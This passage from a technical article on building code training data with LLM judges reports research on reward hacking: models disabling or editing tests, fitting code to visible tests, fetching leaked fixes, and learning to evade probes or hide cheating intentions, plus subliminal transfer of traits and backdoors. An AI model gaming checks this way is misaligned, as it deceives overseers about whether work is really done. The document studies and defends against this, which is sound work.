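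To test the feedback, the researchers had two models revise programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Each problem had eight starting programs, and each program could go through eight revisions. With Arbiter, the process kept the first version it accepted, or the eighth revision if it accepted none. Without feedback, it kept the eighth revision. Official tests gave these average scores out of 100:

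| Feedback | GPT-OSS-120B, easier | GPT-OSS-120B, medium | GPT-OSS-120B, hardest | Qwen3.6-35B, easier | Qwen3.6-35B, medium | Qwen3.6-35B, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 73.8 | 62.8 | 12.8 | 69.5 | 52.4 | 9.5 |
| None, only the previous code | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.8 | 52.4 | 38.9 | 5.8 |
| Verdict and input generator | 95.8 | 84.0 | 26.3 | 90.1 | 62.4 | 6.4 |
| Verdict and diagnosis | 93.3 | 85.0 | 32.8 | 95.6 | 66.4 | 12.3 |
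| All three | 94.7 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 93.1 | 62.4 | 11.0 |

Revision without feedback improved GPT-OSS-120B's programs but harmed Qwen's. On the easier problems, Qwen's final versions averaged 52.4, while the best of its eight revisions averaged 93.6, because it often wrote a good program and then made it worse in later revisions. Part of Arbiter's benefit therefore came from stopping at the right time.

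The diagnosis itself also helped. It led to higher scores than the input generator under the same stopping rule in 10 of 12 comparisons, some of which used a second way of scoring the revisions. Adding the generator to the diagnosis brought no consistent benefit. Failing inputs might still help a reviser, because the models received the code that generates an input rather than the input itself, and only when Arbiter had suspected a suitable bug. That happened in 27% of its reviews of GPT-OSS's programs and 51% of its reviews of Qwen's.

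In another condition, the models received the official verdict and score after each revision, but no explanation. Judged by the best of up to eight revisions, both models did worse with this correct but unexplained feedback than with Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis, at every level of difficulty. On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS scored 39.1 with Arbiter's feedback and 35.5 with the official feedback, while Qwen scored 20.1 and 17.4.

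Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and found 83% correct. Among the correct diagnoses of a real bug, 82% pointed to the code responsible and 54% also described the correct behavior. Of the 65 incorrect diagnoses, 37 claimed a bug in a program that had earned full marks, and no valid failing input confirmed the claim. A reviser that acted on those diagnoses could break working code.

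During revision, Arbiter accepted 9.7% of GPT-OSS's wrong programs and 2.7% of Qwen's. Given how many of the programs were correct, only about 4% of the accepted GPT-OSS programs and 3% of the accepted Qwen programs were wrong. These figures combine easy and hard problems. In a separate test on the harder problems of USACO-Judge, where a third of the programs were correct, about 22% of the programs that one training version of Arbiter accepted were wrong. Arbiter runs code, but it still faces the trade-off between false passes and lost hard prompts. Penalising false passes more heavily in training reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong to 19%, but it also reduced the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted from 77% to 63%.

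Most of the benefit can come in the first round of revision. On the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 240 out of 600 before revision, 357 after one round with Arbiter and 385 after four. The threshold for a gold medal was 361. With official feedback and the same limit on submissions, the model reached 335, although the two approaches used different amounts of computing power.

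### Getting repairs instead of approval

Feedback is most likely to fix code when it identifies a case where the program fails and the part responsible. A judge can sometimes find both by reading the code, but running the program lets it check its diagnosis before requesting a revision. Asking for clearer names or fuller comments can make code easier to maintain, but it can also raise the judge's score without fixing a bug. Developers who want those improvements should request them after the program works, then rerun the tests.

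The final judge should see only the task and the finished answer. The essay experiment supports leaving out the earlier exchange, as does Zhao and colleagues' finding that merely describing an answer as revised can change a judge's choice. Where code can run, the developer should also hide some tests from the reviser, which may otherwise write code that handles only the cases in the feedback.

To decide how many rounds to allow, a developer can check a sample of the answers that each round adds. A developer who looked only at the overall share of correct answers might continue long after most of the new ones were wrong. In the example at the start of this section, 52% of all accepted answers are correct after five attempts, but only 18% of those added by the fourth and fifth attempts are. Prompts that still have no accepted answer after the last allowed round need a stronger model or better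 feedback. If neither is available, it is safer to drop those prompts than to keep revising until the judge accepts a wrong answer.

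## Can cheating pass from the training data into the model despite filtering?

A wrong answer can pass a weak test by accident or through cheating, also called reward hacking. A model can cheat by writing code that recognises the test's inputs, changing the test, or copying a solution it was supposed to work out. Cheating is the more serious problem in training data, because a student model that learns to cheat on one task may also cheat on others.

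### How cheating gets into the data

Cheating is most likely when a teacher model can't solve a problem but can still make the test pass. A filter that checks only the test result will keep the resulting answer. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that frontier coding models tried to recover an existing answer instead of working one out mostly on the hardest problems.

As with other false passes, cheats can make up many of the accepted answers to hard prompts even when the teacher rarely cheats. If a teacher cheats successfully in 2% of the attempts it would otherwise fail, cheats make up about 28% ($0.019 / 0.069$) of the accepted answers to a prompt it solves honestly 5% of the time. For a prompt it solves honestly 90% of the time, they make up about 0.2%.

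Revision gives the model more opportunities to cheat. A pipeline may let it change the tests it failed, as Llama 3's did, or revise an answer until a judge misses the fault.

### What 1.2% of the data did in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces cheating from a teacher's answers to the models trained on them. It turns Countdown, the number puzzle that Chandra and colleagues also used, into a small programming task. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. It returns both files, so it can change the test or the puzzle itself instead of solving the puzzle.

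This design makes cheating easy to measure. The researchers run the returned test and also check the answer against the original puzzle. They count the answer as a cheat if it passes the test but doesn't solve the puzzle.

The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 answers. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers applied the usual filter and kept every answer that passed its test. This left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2% (roughly 190) were cheats.

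They then studied eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded each model for passing the test, plus a small amount for correct formatting, and never used the check against the original puzzle. When the models went straight into RL, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the filtered examples before RL, with these results:

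| Model | Share of answers that cheated during RL |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-8B | 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-4B | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Below 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | No sustained cheating |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near zero |

Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation. Its rate of correct solutions fell as it cheated more, so RL replaced an ability the model already had with cheating. Khalifa and colleagues don't know why Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating, but they suggest that differences in its earlier training may be the reason.

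The models cheated on almost no puzzles at the start of RL, so a developer who tested them on the same task right after SFT would have found little wrong. RL can still amplify a rare behavior, because it reinforces the attempts at each puzzle that score above that puzzle's average. It can't reinforce cheating that never happens, but if SFT has made the model cheat in one attempt out of a hundred, some of those cheats will occur on puzzles where the honest attempts fail, and each will earn the full reward.

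Qwen2.5-7B may also have learned a particular way of cheating from the examples. After SFT and RL, it nearly always disabled the test, much as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the puzzle to one it could solve. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the researchers showed each model up to three tests, hid the rest, and measured the rate of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests. The rate rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after SFT and RL, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, the three models reached rates of 10% to 14%.

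These cheats were different, usually code written to fit the visible tests, so the models had learned more than one way to cheat. The rates are less certain than those for Countdown because GPT-5-nano judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 out of 1.

### How much contamination it takes

The models that resisted cheating might have seen too few examples of it. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, replacing honest examples with cheating ones to keep the size fixed. They then trained three models with 3 billion parameters on each dataset.

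More contamination led to earlier cheating in all three models. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every contamination level. With 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%. With 10% or 20% contamination, both reached roughly 45% to 52%.

The researchers conclude that the proportion of cheating examples caused the difference. But in a dataset of fixed size, doubling the proportion also doubles the number, so this test can't separate the two effects. Comparing it with the first experiment separates them, though not exactly, because the amount of training also differed. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 cheating examples out of 15,599, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 out of 2,000. It cheated more after training on fewer cheating examples, which made up a larger share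 of the data.

The test didn't include a dataset without cheating examples, which matters most for Qwen2.5-3B. That model had reached a cheating rate of about 60% through RL alone, compared with 19% after SFT on the dataset with 5% contamination. Training on mostly honest solutions may have given this model some protection against cheating, even though the dataset included some cheats.

### Removing the cheating examples first

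For a data pipeline, the most useful result is that filtering the SFT data kept cheating near zero throughout RL in Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had cheated on 96% of puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues removed all the cheating examples, about 190 of 15,599, before SFT and then ran the same RL. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles correctly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

The other remedies were applied during RL, to a model that had already learned from the contaminated data. Reducing the reward for detected cheats brought cheating below 20% and let the model keep improving at the puzzle. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but they hurt performance, and with the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

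Khalifa and colleagues were able to remove every cheat because they could check each answer exactly against the original puzzle. A pipeline for real software rarely has an exact check. If a judge caught 90% of the cheats in this dataset, about 19 would remain, or 0.12% of the examples. The experiment doesn't show whether so few would be harmless, because it didn't include any share of cheats between zero and 1.2%.

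A pipeline can prevent some cheating without a judge. In Countdown-Code, every cheat required a change to the test or to the given numbers, so comparing the returned files with the originals would have exposed them all. A pipeline can also run its own copy of the tests and ignore the model's changes to them. Neither measure catches code that recognises the tests' inputs. To catch such code, the pipeline needs hidden tests or a judge that reads the solution.

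### When cheating rises without a cheating answer

In August 2025, researchers tested whether training could increase cheating even when every answer in the data was honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass every test only by writing code to fit the wrong one.

The experiment had three steps:

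1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing code for particular cases. With this prompt, it cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a judge and their own reading to remove any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and its final code.
3. They removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result.

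The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same type. When the researchers left the prompt that encouraged cheating in the training data, cheating fell. Both training sets had the same answers, so the increase came from pairing those answers with a prompt that didn't account for how they were written.

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the reasoning in the examples. In some of them, the model considers fitting its code to the faulty test but then writes a correct solution. That reasoning is a response to the encouraging prompt. When the prompt is left out of training, the model learns to think about passing the tests without being asked, and it sometimes fits its code to them.

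Readers of the published results asked whether the data was as clean as claimed. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. The researchers replied that most of the reasoning looked innocent. In a random sample of ten, they considered two clearly suspicious and one borderline. Several readers suggested training on the code alone, without the reasoning. The researchers agreed this would be valuable, but the experiment didn't include it, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

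Another reader pointed out that the judge might have missed some cheats. The researchers had found two or three such cases by hand and removed them, which was practical because the dataset was small. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed to identify the cheat. Still, 146 examples from one type of task are limited evidence for a general claim.

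Results also varied between models. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. For those two, the benefit of seeing honest final answers probably outweighed the harm from the reasoning. The researchers replied that in every model, dropping the encouraging prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. This supports the claim that changing the prompt matters, but it doesn't show that such data always makes a model worse.

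One of their comparisons is less convincing. They reported that training on honest answers with the encouraging prompt removed produced nearly as much cheating as training entirely on cheats with the prompt left in. As a reader objected, a model trained the second way may learn to cheat only when told to, so the comparison doesn't fairly measure how harmful cheating examples are.

The researchers don't think this effect explains why current frontier models cheat. It still matters for revision because a revised response also comes from a different prompt than the one in the training set. If a pipeline asks the model to make a failed test pass, and the revised answer includes reasoning about how to satisfy that test, the student may learn to reason that way from the start. The experiment didn't test revised answers, but a developer can easily reduce the risk by asking the reviser for a correct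 program instead of one that passes the test, and by checking the reasoning as well as the code.

### Changing the prompt to reduce cheating

The same group later reversed the mismatch between prompts, in a method they call recontextualization. They generated answers with a prompt that discouraged cheating, then trained the model on those answers with a prompt that allowed or encouraged it. The training examples therefore showed good behaviour even when the prompt permitted cheating.

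The experiment used short Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. Ordinary training on the answers that passed the most tests increased cheating. Recontextualization, which changes the prompt between generating the answers and training on them, reduced it. It worked best when the prompt asked for a general solution during generation and allowed the model to do anything to pass the tests during training.

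The method doesn't require a perfect filter, so it is attractive when cheats are hard to detect. Its main drawback is that the training answers no longer do what their prompts ask, and the researchers found some decline in how well the models followed instructions. They also warn that the method may work less well over long training runs.

Khalifa and colleagues tried a related method, inoculation prompting, in which they told the model about the loophole in the test during RL. The model cheated nearly every time, but cheating almost disappeared when they removed this information afterwards. But the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered, so removing the cheating examples before SFT worked better.

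### Traits that survive in unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in July 2025. They gave a teacher a preference, such as for cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before fine-tuning.

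A content filter can't stop this, because no individual example contains anything objectionable. The information lies in small differences in which numbers the teacher chooses. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer.

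Subliminal learning also occurs in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a given preference paraphrased text, and strict filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or hinted at the preference. Students still acquired some of the five preferences tested. The effect was strong for two, weak for two and not significant for one.

The original experiments suggested that traits pass from teacher to student only if the two share a base model. Some later results agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that none of the three animal preferences it tested transferred between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Tracing Subliminal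 Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two models didn't need to share their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Transfer is therefore more likely when the models are closely related, but using an unrelated teacher doesn't rule it out.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In one case, training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share fell to 12.9% when they tested the same student without the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that LoRA wasn't necessary.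 That paper used models that had only been pretrained, while Nief and colleagues used chat models, which may explain the difference.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) studies traits closer to cheating at code than a love of wolves is. It shows that students can acquire abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. It also applies the method to a teacher that the researchers had steered towards hacking. In the backdoor and hacking experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. These probabilities carry more information than the finished text that most coding pipelines store, so the results may overstate the risk for such pipelines.

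The conditions for subliminal learning are common in coding pipelines, because developers often train a model on selected answers from the same model or a closely related one. Subliminal learning may also have contributed to the result of the experiment with 146 honest answers, in which the effect was strongest for GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written them. It can't explain the whole result, since the choice of prompt also affected the other models. The risk of subliminal learning is a reason to avoid using a teacher with a known tendency to cheat, even if a filter removes every cheat it can detect.

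### How developers screen for cheating now

Recent pipelines have begun checking for cheating even when a solution passes its tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose SFT data came from an earlier version of the same model, filtered for correctness and quality. During RL on software-engineering and command-line tasks, an additional judge looked for signs of cheating in each answer that passed its tests. If the judge flagged an answer, its correctness score was set to zero, no higher than a failing answer's.

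The developers updated the judge's rubric during training as the model found new ways to cheat. They also monitored the model's reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but didn't use these signs to set rewards. Penalising such reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

Reflection also tried to remove opportunities for cheating before training began. For command-line tasks, it gave an adversarial agent a list of known cheats and had it try to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection dropped every task on which the agent succeeded. This prevents cheats that a judge might miss when checking individual answers, but it may also remove useful problems whose only fault is a weak test.

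Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar effort. In early experiments, the model often looked for a published fix instead of repairing the code. Xiaomi removed files that could reveal the solution, blocked network access to existing fixes, and had a "hack agent" search for remaining weaknesses. The agent found many that the developers had never seen during training. After each round of repairs, the agent searched again and often found more, until it could no longer cheat in any of the environments.

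Xiaomi also made training examples from a set of early cases of cheating. In each case, the model reviewed its faulty reasoning, revised the step where it went wrong, and continued the task without cheating. The developers added these corrected examples to a stage of training before SFT and RL. They report that this improved the model's behavior but give no figures, so it's unclear how much the examples contributed beyond the other safeguards.

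During RL, a grader compared several attempts at the same task, inspected the code and could run further tests. When it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, it set the reward to zero. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both versions of the model, though this figure excludes cheats that the grader missed. The comparison with Countdown-Code shows why the reward matters. Its contamination was below 2%, but its cheats entered the training data as good answers, while the confirmed cheats here received no reward.

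The grader also helped with behavior short of outright cheating. Xiaomi found that models trained without it increasingly suppressed errors, loosened input checks and added speculative code to try to pass the tests, while models trained with it wrote smaller, more precise changes. A filter that checks only for tampering would miss these workarounds, which a student model could learn just as easily.

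### Discarding flagged answers or penalising them

After a judge flags an answer, a developer can drop it from training or use it to teach the model what to avoid. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two approaches in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B and a coding task in which the model could cheat by interfering with the test. They ran each version ten times.

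Strong penalties suppressed cheating more than weak ones, which did little, but they also put more pressure on the model to avoid detection. When the detector was a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, discarding flagged answers avoided teaching the model to change that activity to escape the probe. The model could still cheat in ways the probe had never detected. When the detector was a judge that read the answers, discarding had no advantage over penalising.

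The judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training. Wong and colleagues compared real detectors with simulated ones that made random mistakes. The simulated detectors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a judge that consistently accepts a certain type of cheat, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn. More capable judges performed better during training, although all the judges had performed similarly in the initial test.

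These results come from RL, where the model adapts to the judge at every step. In a single round of SFT, the answers already exist, so the model can't adapt to the judge during filtering. Discarding is then the simpler choice, and the removal test in Countdown-Code supports it. The cheats that the judge consistently misses still matter, because they remain in the data.

Wong and colleagues also found that easier problems reduced cheating. Without a detector, all runs on their hardest dataset ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on the easiest. When a model can earn rewards honestly, training has more honest behavior to reinforce. But using easier problems conflicts with the aim of keeping as many hard prompts as possible. A reasonable compromise is to keep only the hard prompts that the model or its teacher sometimes solves honestly. Reflection applied a version of this rule to its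 command-line tasks, dropping any that a strong model failed to solve within a set number of attempts.

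## What drifts when the loop is run again and again?

Each round's newly trained model writes the answers for the next round, so a judge's preference that did little harm in one round is applied again to answers it has already shaped. The answers can drift in length, style or variety while remaining correct, and the model's ability to solve problems can rise or fall. The judge's standard can also change if the developer replaces the judge with a newer model, or if the same judge has to grade answers unlike the ones it was tested on.

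### How a small preference compounds

Suppose the judge keeps answers of type $y$ with probability $r(y)$, and the next model reproduces the kept answers in the same proportions. If $p_t(y)$ is the share of type $y$ after $t$ rounds, then

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,r(y)}{\sum_z p_t(z)\,r(z)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every type, so only the factor $r(y)$ changes the balance between types. Over $t$ rounds this gives

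$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,r(y)^t.$$

Take two correct versions of a function, one with comments and one without. The model starts by writing each version half the time, and the judge keeps 90% of the commented versions and 60% of the plain ones. Each round multiplies the ratio of commented to plain code by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$:

| Rounds | Commented | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
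| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

Tests would show no change, because both versions work. A weaker preference shifts the mix more slowly. If the judge keeps 85% of the plain versions instead of 60%, commented code reaches 64% after ten rounds. A style that starts out rare can almost vanish. With the original rates, plain code that starts at 5% falls to 0.7% after five rounds.

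The same arithmetic makes filtering useful. If a judge keeps 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by 4.5. If the model initially solves a prompt 30% of the time, the share of correct answers rises to 66% after one round and 90% after two. If it never solves the prompt, the share stays at zero. And if the judge never detects a bug, it keeps the buggy code as often as correct code, so more rounds won't remove the bug.

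*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a selector that picks one of $K$ samples, usually one with a high score. A model that trains only on the selected samples ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start. The guaranteed gain in score each round is proportional to how much the scores vary, so drift slows as the outputs become alike. Comparing fewer samples also slows drift, because no output can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round. The paper's experiments used images and simple artificial data, so they only suggest what a coding pipeline might do.

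Real pipelines don't meet all the assumptions behind the formula. Fine-tuning may move a model only part of the way towards its new data. New prompts may call for different styles, and a mix of teachers can bring back styles that the student has stopped using. Many developers also add human-written data, which can stop the drift before one style replaces the others. In the example, if half of each round's training set is fresh human code, split evenly between the two styles, the commented share levels off at 59%. With 10% fresh human code, it levels off at 87%. Human code helps most if it bypasses the judge, because the 59% rises to 68% if the judge filters it too.

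### How much variety one pass removes

A model's answers can lose much of their variety before any loop repeats. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

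Two lines of the model, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning, in that order. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For SFT, Think trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teachers. Instruct started from Think's SFT model and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

Across 15 tasks, Think lost an average of 62% of the base model's variety at SFT, and Instruct lost 38%. DPO removed another 4 percentage points from Think and 23 from Instruct, leaving both with a little over a third of the original variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when variety disappears, and advise developers to use more than one or two teachers.

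Their measurements on two Python benchmarks support that advice less clearly:

| Stage | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.411 | 0.291 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.109 | 0.081 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Think, final | 0.117 | 0.089 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Instruct, final | 0.093 | 0.069 |

On HumanEval, variety after SFT was 73% below the base model's in both the Think and Instruct lines, even though Instruct drew on a wider range of sources. On MBPP, it was 72% lower in Think and 62% lower in Instruct.

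Most of this loss of diversity was harmless. A base model writes many different wrong programs, and training removes them. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that reduced variety among correct answers accounts for less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP.

A loop that uses rejection sampling could still suffer if correct answers become less varied, because drawing more answers helps only if they differ. With one attempt per problem, Think solved 87.7% of HumanEval and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%. That lead is about four of the benchmark's 164 problems, and some of HumanEval overlaps with the training data, so the result is weak evidence that lost variety held Think back.

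### Five rounds on Python problems

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, ran a loop on code and measured what happened to the model's abilities. They used Gemma 2 2B and 374 training problems from MBPP. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the results. They compared training on all the solutions with training on only those that passed the tests. In a further version, they added extra answers to the problems the model had failed. After five rounds, the results were:

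| Training data | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 32 attempts | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.7% | 69.8% | 27.4% |
| All solutions | 22.7% | 39.6% | 19.4% |
| Passing solutions only | 62.6% | 69.0% | 32.0% |
| Passing solutions and extra answers | 69.0% | 84.0% | 32.8% |

Without a filter, the model got worse, which researchers call model collapse. Its success rate on a single attempt at the training problems didn't change, but it solved far fewer of them within 32 attempts, so it had lost less common solutions that sometimes worked. Meta's largest Llama 3 model also gained nothing from training on its own unverified answers.

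With a filter, the model's success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the share of training problems it could solve within 32 attempts stayed the same. It became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, as the repeated-selection formula predicts. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, and a model judge would probably do worse.

The extra answers came from the original Gemma model, which had a fixed number of attempts to divide among the failed problems. If it found no correct solution, a wrong one went into the training set. With these answers added, the trained model could solve more of the training problems, but its test score barely changed. Putting the same effort into randomly chosen problems gave a test score of 33.4%, so there was no sign that concentrating on hard problems improved performance on new ones. With so few training problems, a real benefit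 could easily have gone unnoticed.

Amin and colleagues also proved that such a loop can keep improving with very little outside help. In each round, an outside source answers the prompts the model failed, and at least a fraction $\beta$ of its answers are correct. If the filter never makes a mistake and the model learns its training data exactly, the model eventually answers almost every training prompt correctly. With $\beta = 10\%$, the proof guarantees 95% accuracy, with high probability, after 58 rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover new prompts, and no model judge meets the requirement of a perfect filter.

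### How accurate the judge has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many mistakes a filter can make before training on its output fails. In their simplified setting, a model learns to sort points into two classes from labels that another model wrote. A share $e$ of the labels is wrong. The judge keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate if

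$$e < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and gets everything wrong if $e$ is above that value. The condition means that the judge has to keep more correct labels than wrong ones.

A judge that keeps 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones will keep more correct answers than wrong ones as long as fewer than 82% of the answers are wrong. GPT-4-turbo was measured keeping 72% of correct Java functions and 50% of wrong ones, which lowers the limit to 59%. If the model writing the answers solves only one hard prompt in ten, 90% of its answers are wrong, and both judges keep more wrong answers than correct ones.

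Code is unlikely to have such a sharp limit. With two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label, so a model trained on mostly wrong labels learns the opposite of the truth. Wrong programs fail in many ways, and NVIDIA's experiment with wrong solutions showed that they can still be useful training data. The formula is more useful for comparing judges than for predicting whether a dataset will work.

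Feng and colleagues tested that use on two non-coding tasks. In the first, a small model predicted eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. Its 50 most likely answers included an acceptable one 60.4% of the time, but its top answer was acceptable only 19.2% of the time, so a good judge could often have picked a better answer. In the second task, Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 selected which to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selection worked about as well as choosing at random, while Llama 2's own selection produced an improved model. The limit calculated from each judge's selections predicted this ranking of the judges, which is another reason to audit a judge on the pipeline's own output instead of choosing the model that performs best at the task.

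### Where repeated filtering ends up

Feng and colleagues studied a single round of training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked what happens over many rounds with a judge that is slightly wrong. They used linear regression, in which the model estimates a set of numbers $\theta$ from data. The judge has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a synthetic data point only if it lies close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. After $k$ rounds,

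$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{noise},$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1. The first term shrinks with every round, and the noise disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the judge's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right.

If the judge is unbiased, the model keeps improving. If the judge is slightly biased, the model improves at first because filtering removes random errors, but later levels off or gets worse as it takes on the judge's bias. A strongly biased judge makes the model worse than it was at the start. Making the judge stricter changes only how quickly the model reaches the end point.

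By analogy, suppose a model writes no comments, good code has a few, and the judge scores code highest when every line has a comment. Early rounds would improve the code as the model starts to explain difficult steps. Later rounds would clutter it with unnecessary comments, and this would happen sooner with a stricter judge.

Yi and colleagues saw the predicted behaviour in simulations and in a model that generated images of handwritten digits. Strong judges improved the images quickly before progress levelled off, while weak ones soon stopped helping or made the images worse. They also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarised news. Its scores rose, then levelled off without falling, perhaps because the judge compared each summary with one written by a person.

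*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that, in mathematical reasoning, filtered training with a constant amount of data per round improved the model at first and then made it worse. Increasing the amount each round usually prevented the decline. None of these experiments involved code, but they give developers a reason to run the same execution-based benchmark after every round and keep the earlier models in case the latest one is worse.

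### Judges that favour familiar answers

In a repeated loop, a judge often grades its own answers or those of a model trained on them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses the term "self-preference" for a model's tendency to favour its own output, and notes that a model can have this tendency without being able to recognise its own text.

Self-preference is harmless when the judge's own answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it was, using tasks with verifiable answers, including the Python problems in MBPP+. Models that solved more of these problems also judged the solutions more accurately (correlation 0.90). But when a large judge's own program was wrong and another model's was right, the judge still chose its own roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Across the study's tasks, having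 the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this tendency.

A judge that got a problem wrong may simply be unable to tell which program is correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as often, it wasn't favouring itself. They repeated four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. With this control, half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

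In either case, the wrong program gets into the training data. The finding by Roytburg and colleagues mainly changes the remedy. Switching to a judge from another company won't help much if that judge can't solve the problem either.

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of requirements for a story, which contain no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Story requirements are very different from code, but the result is another reason to show the judge only the task and the answer.

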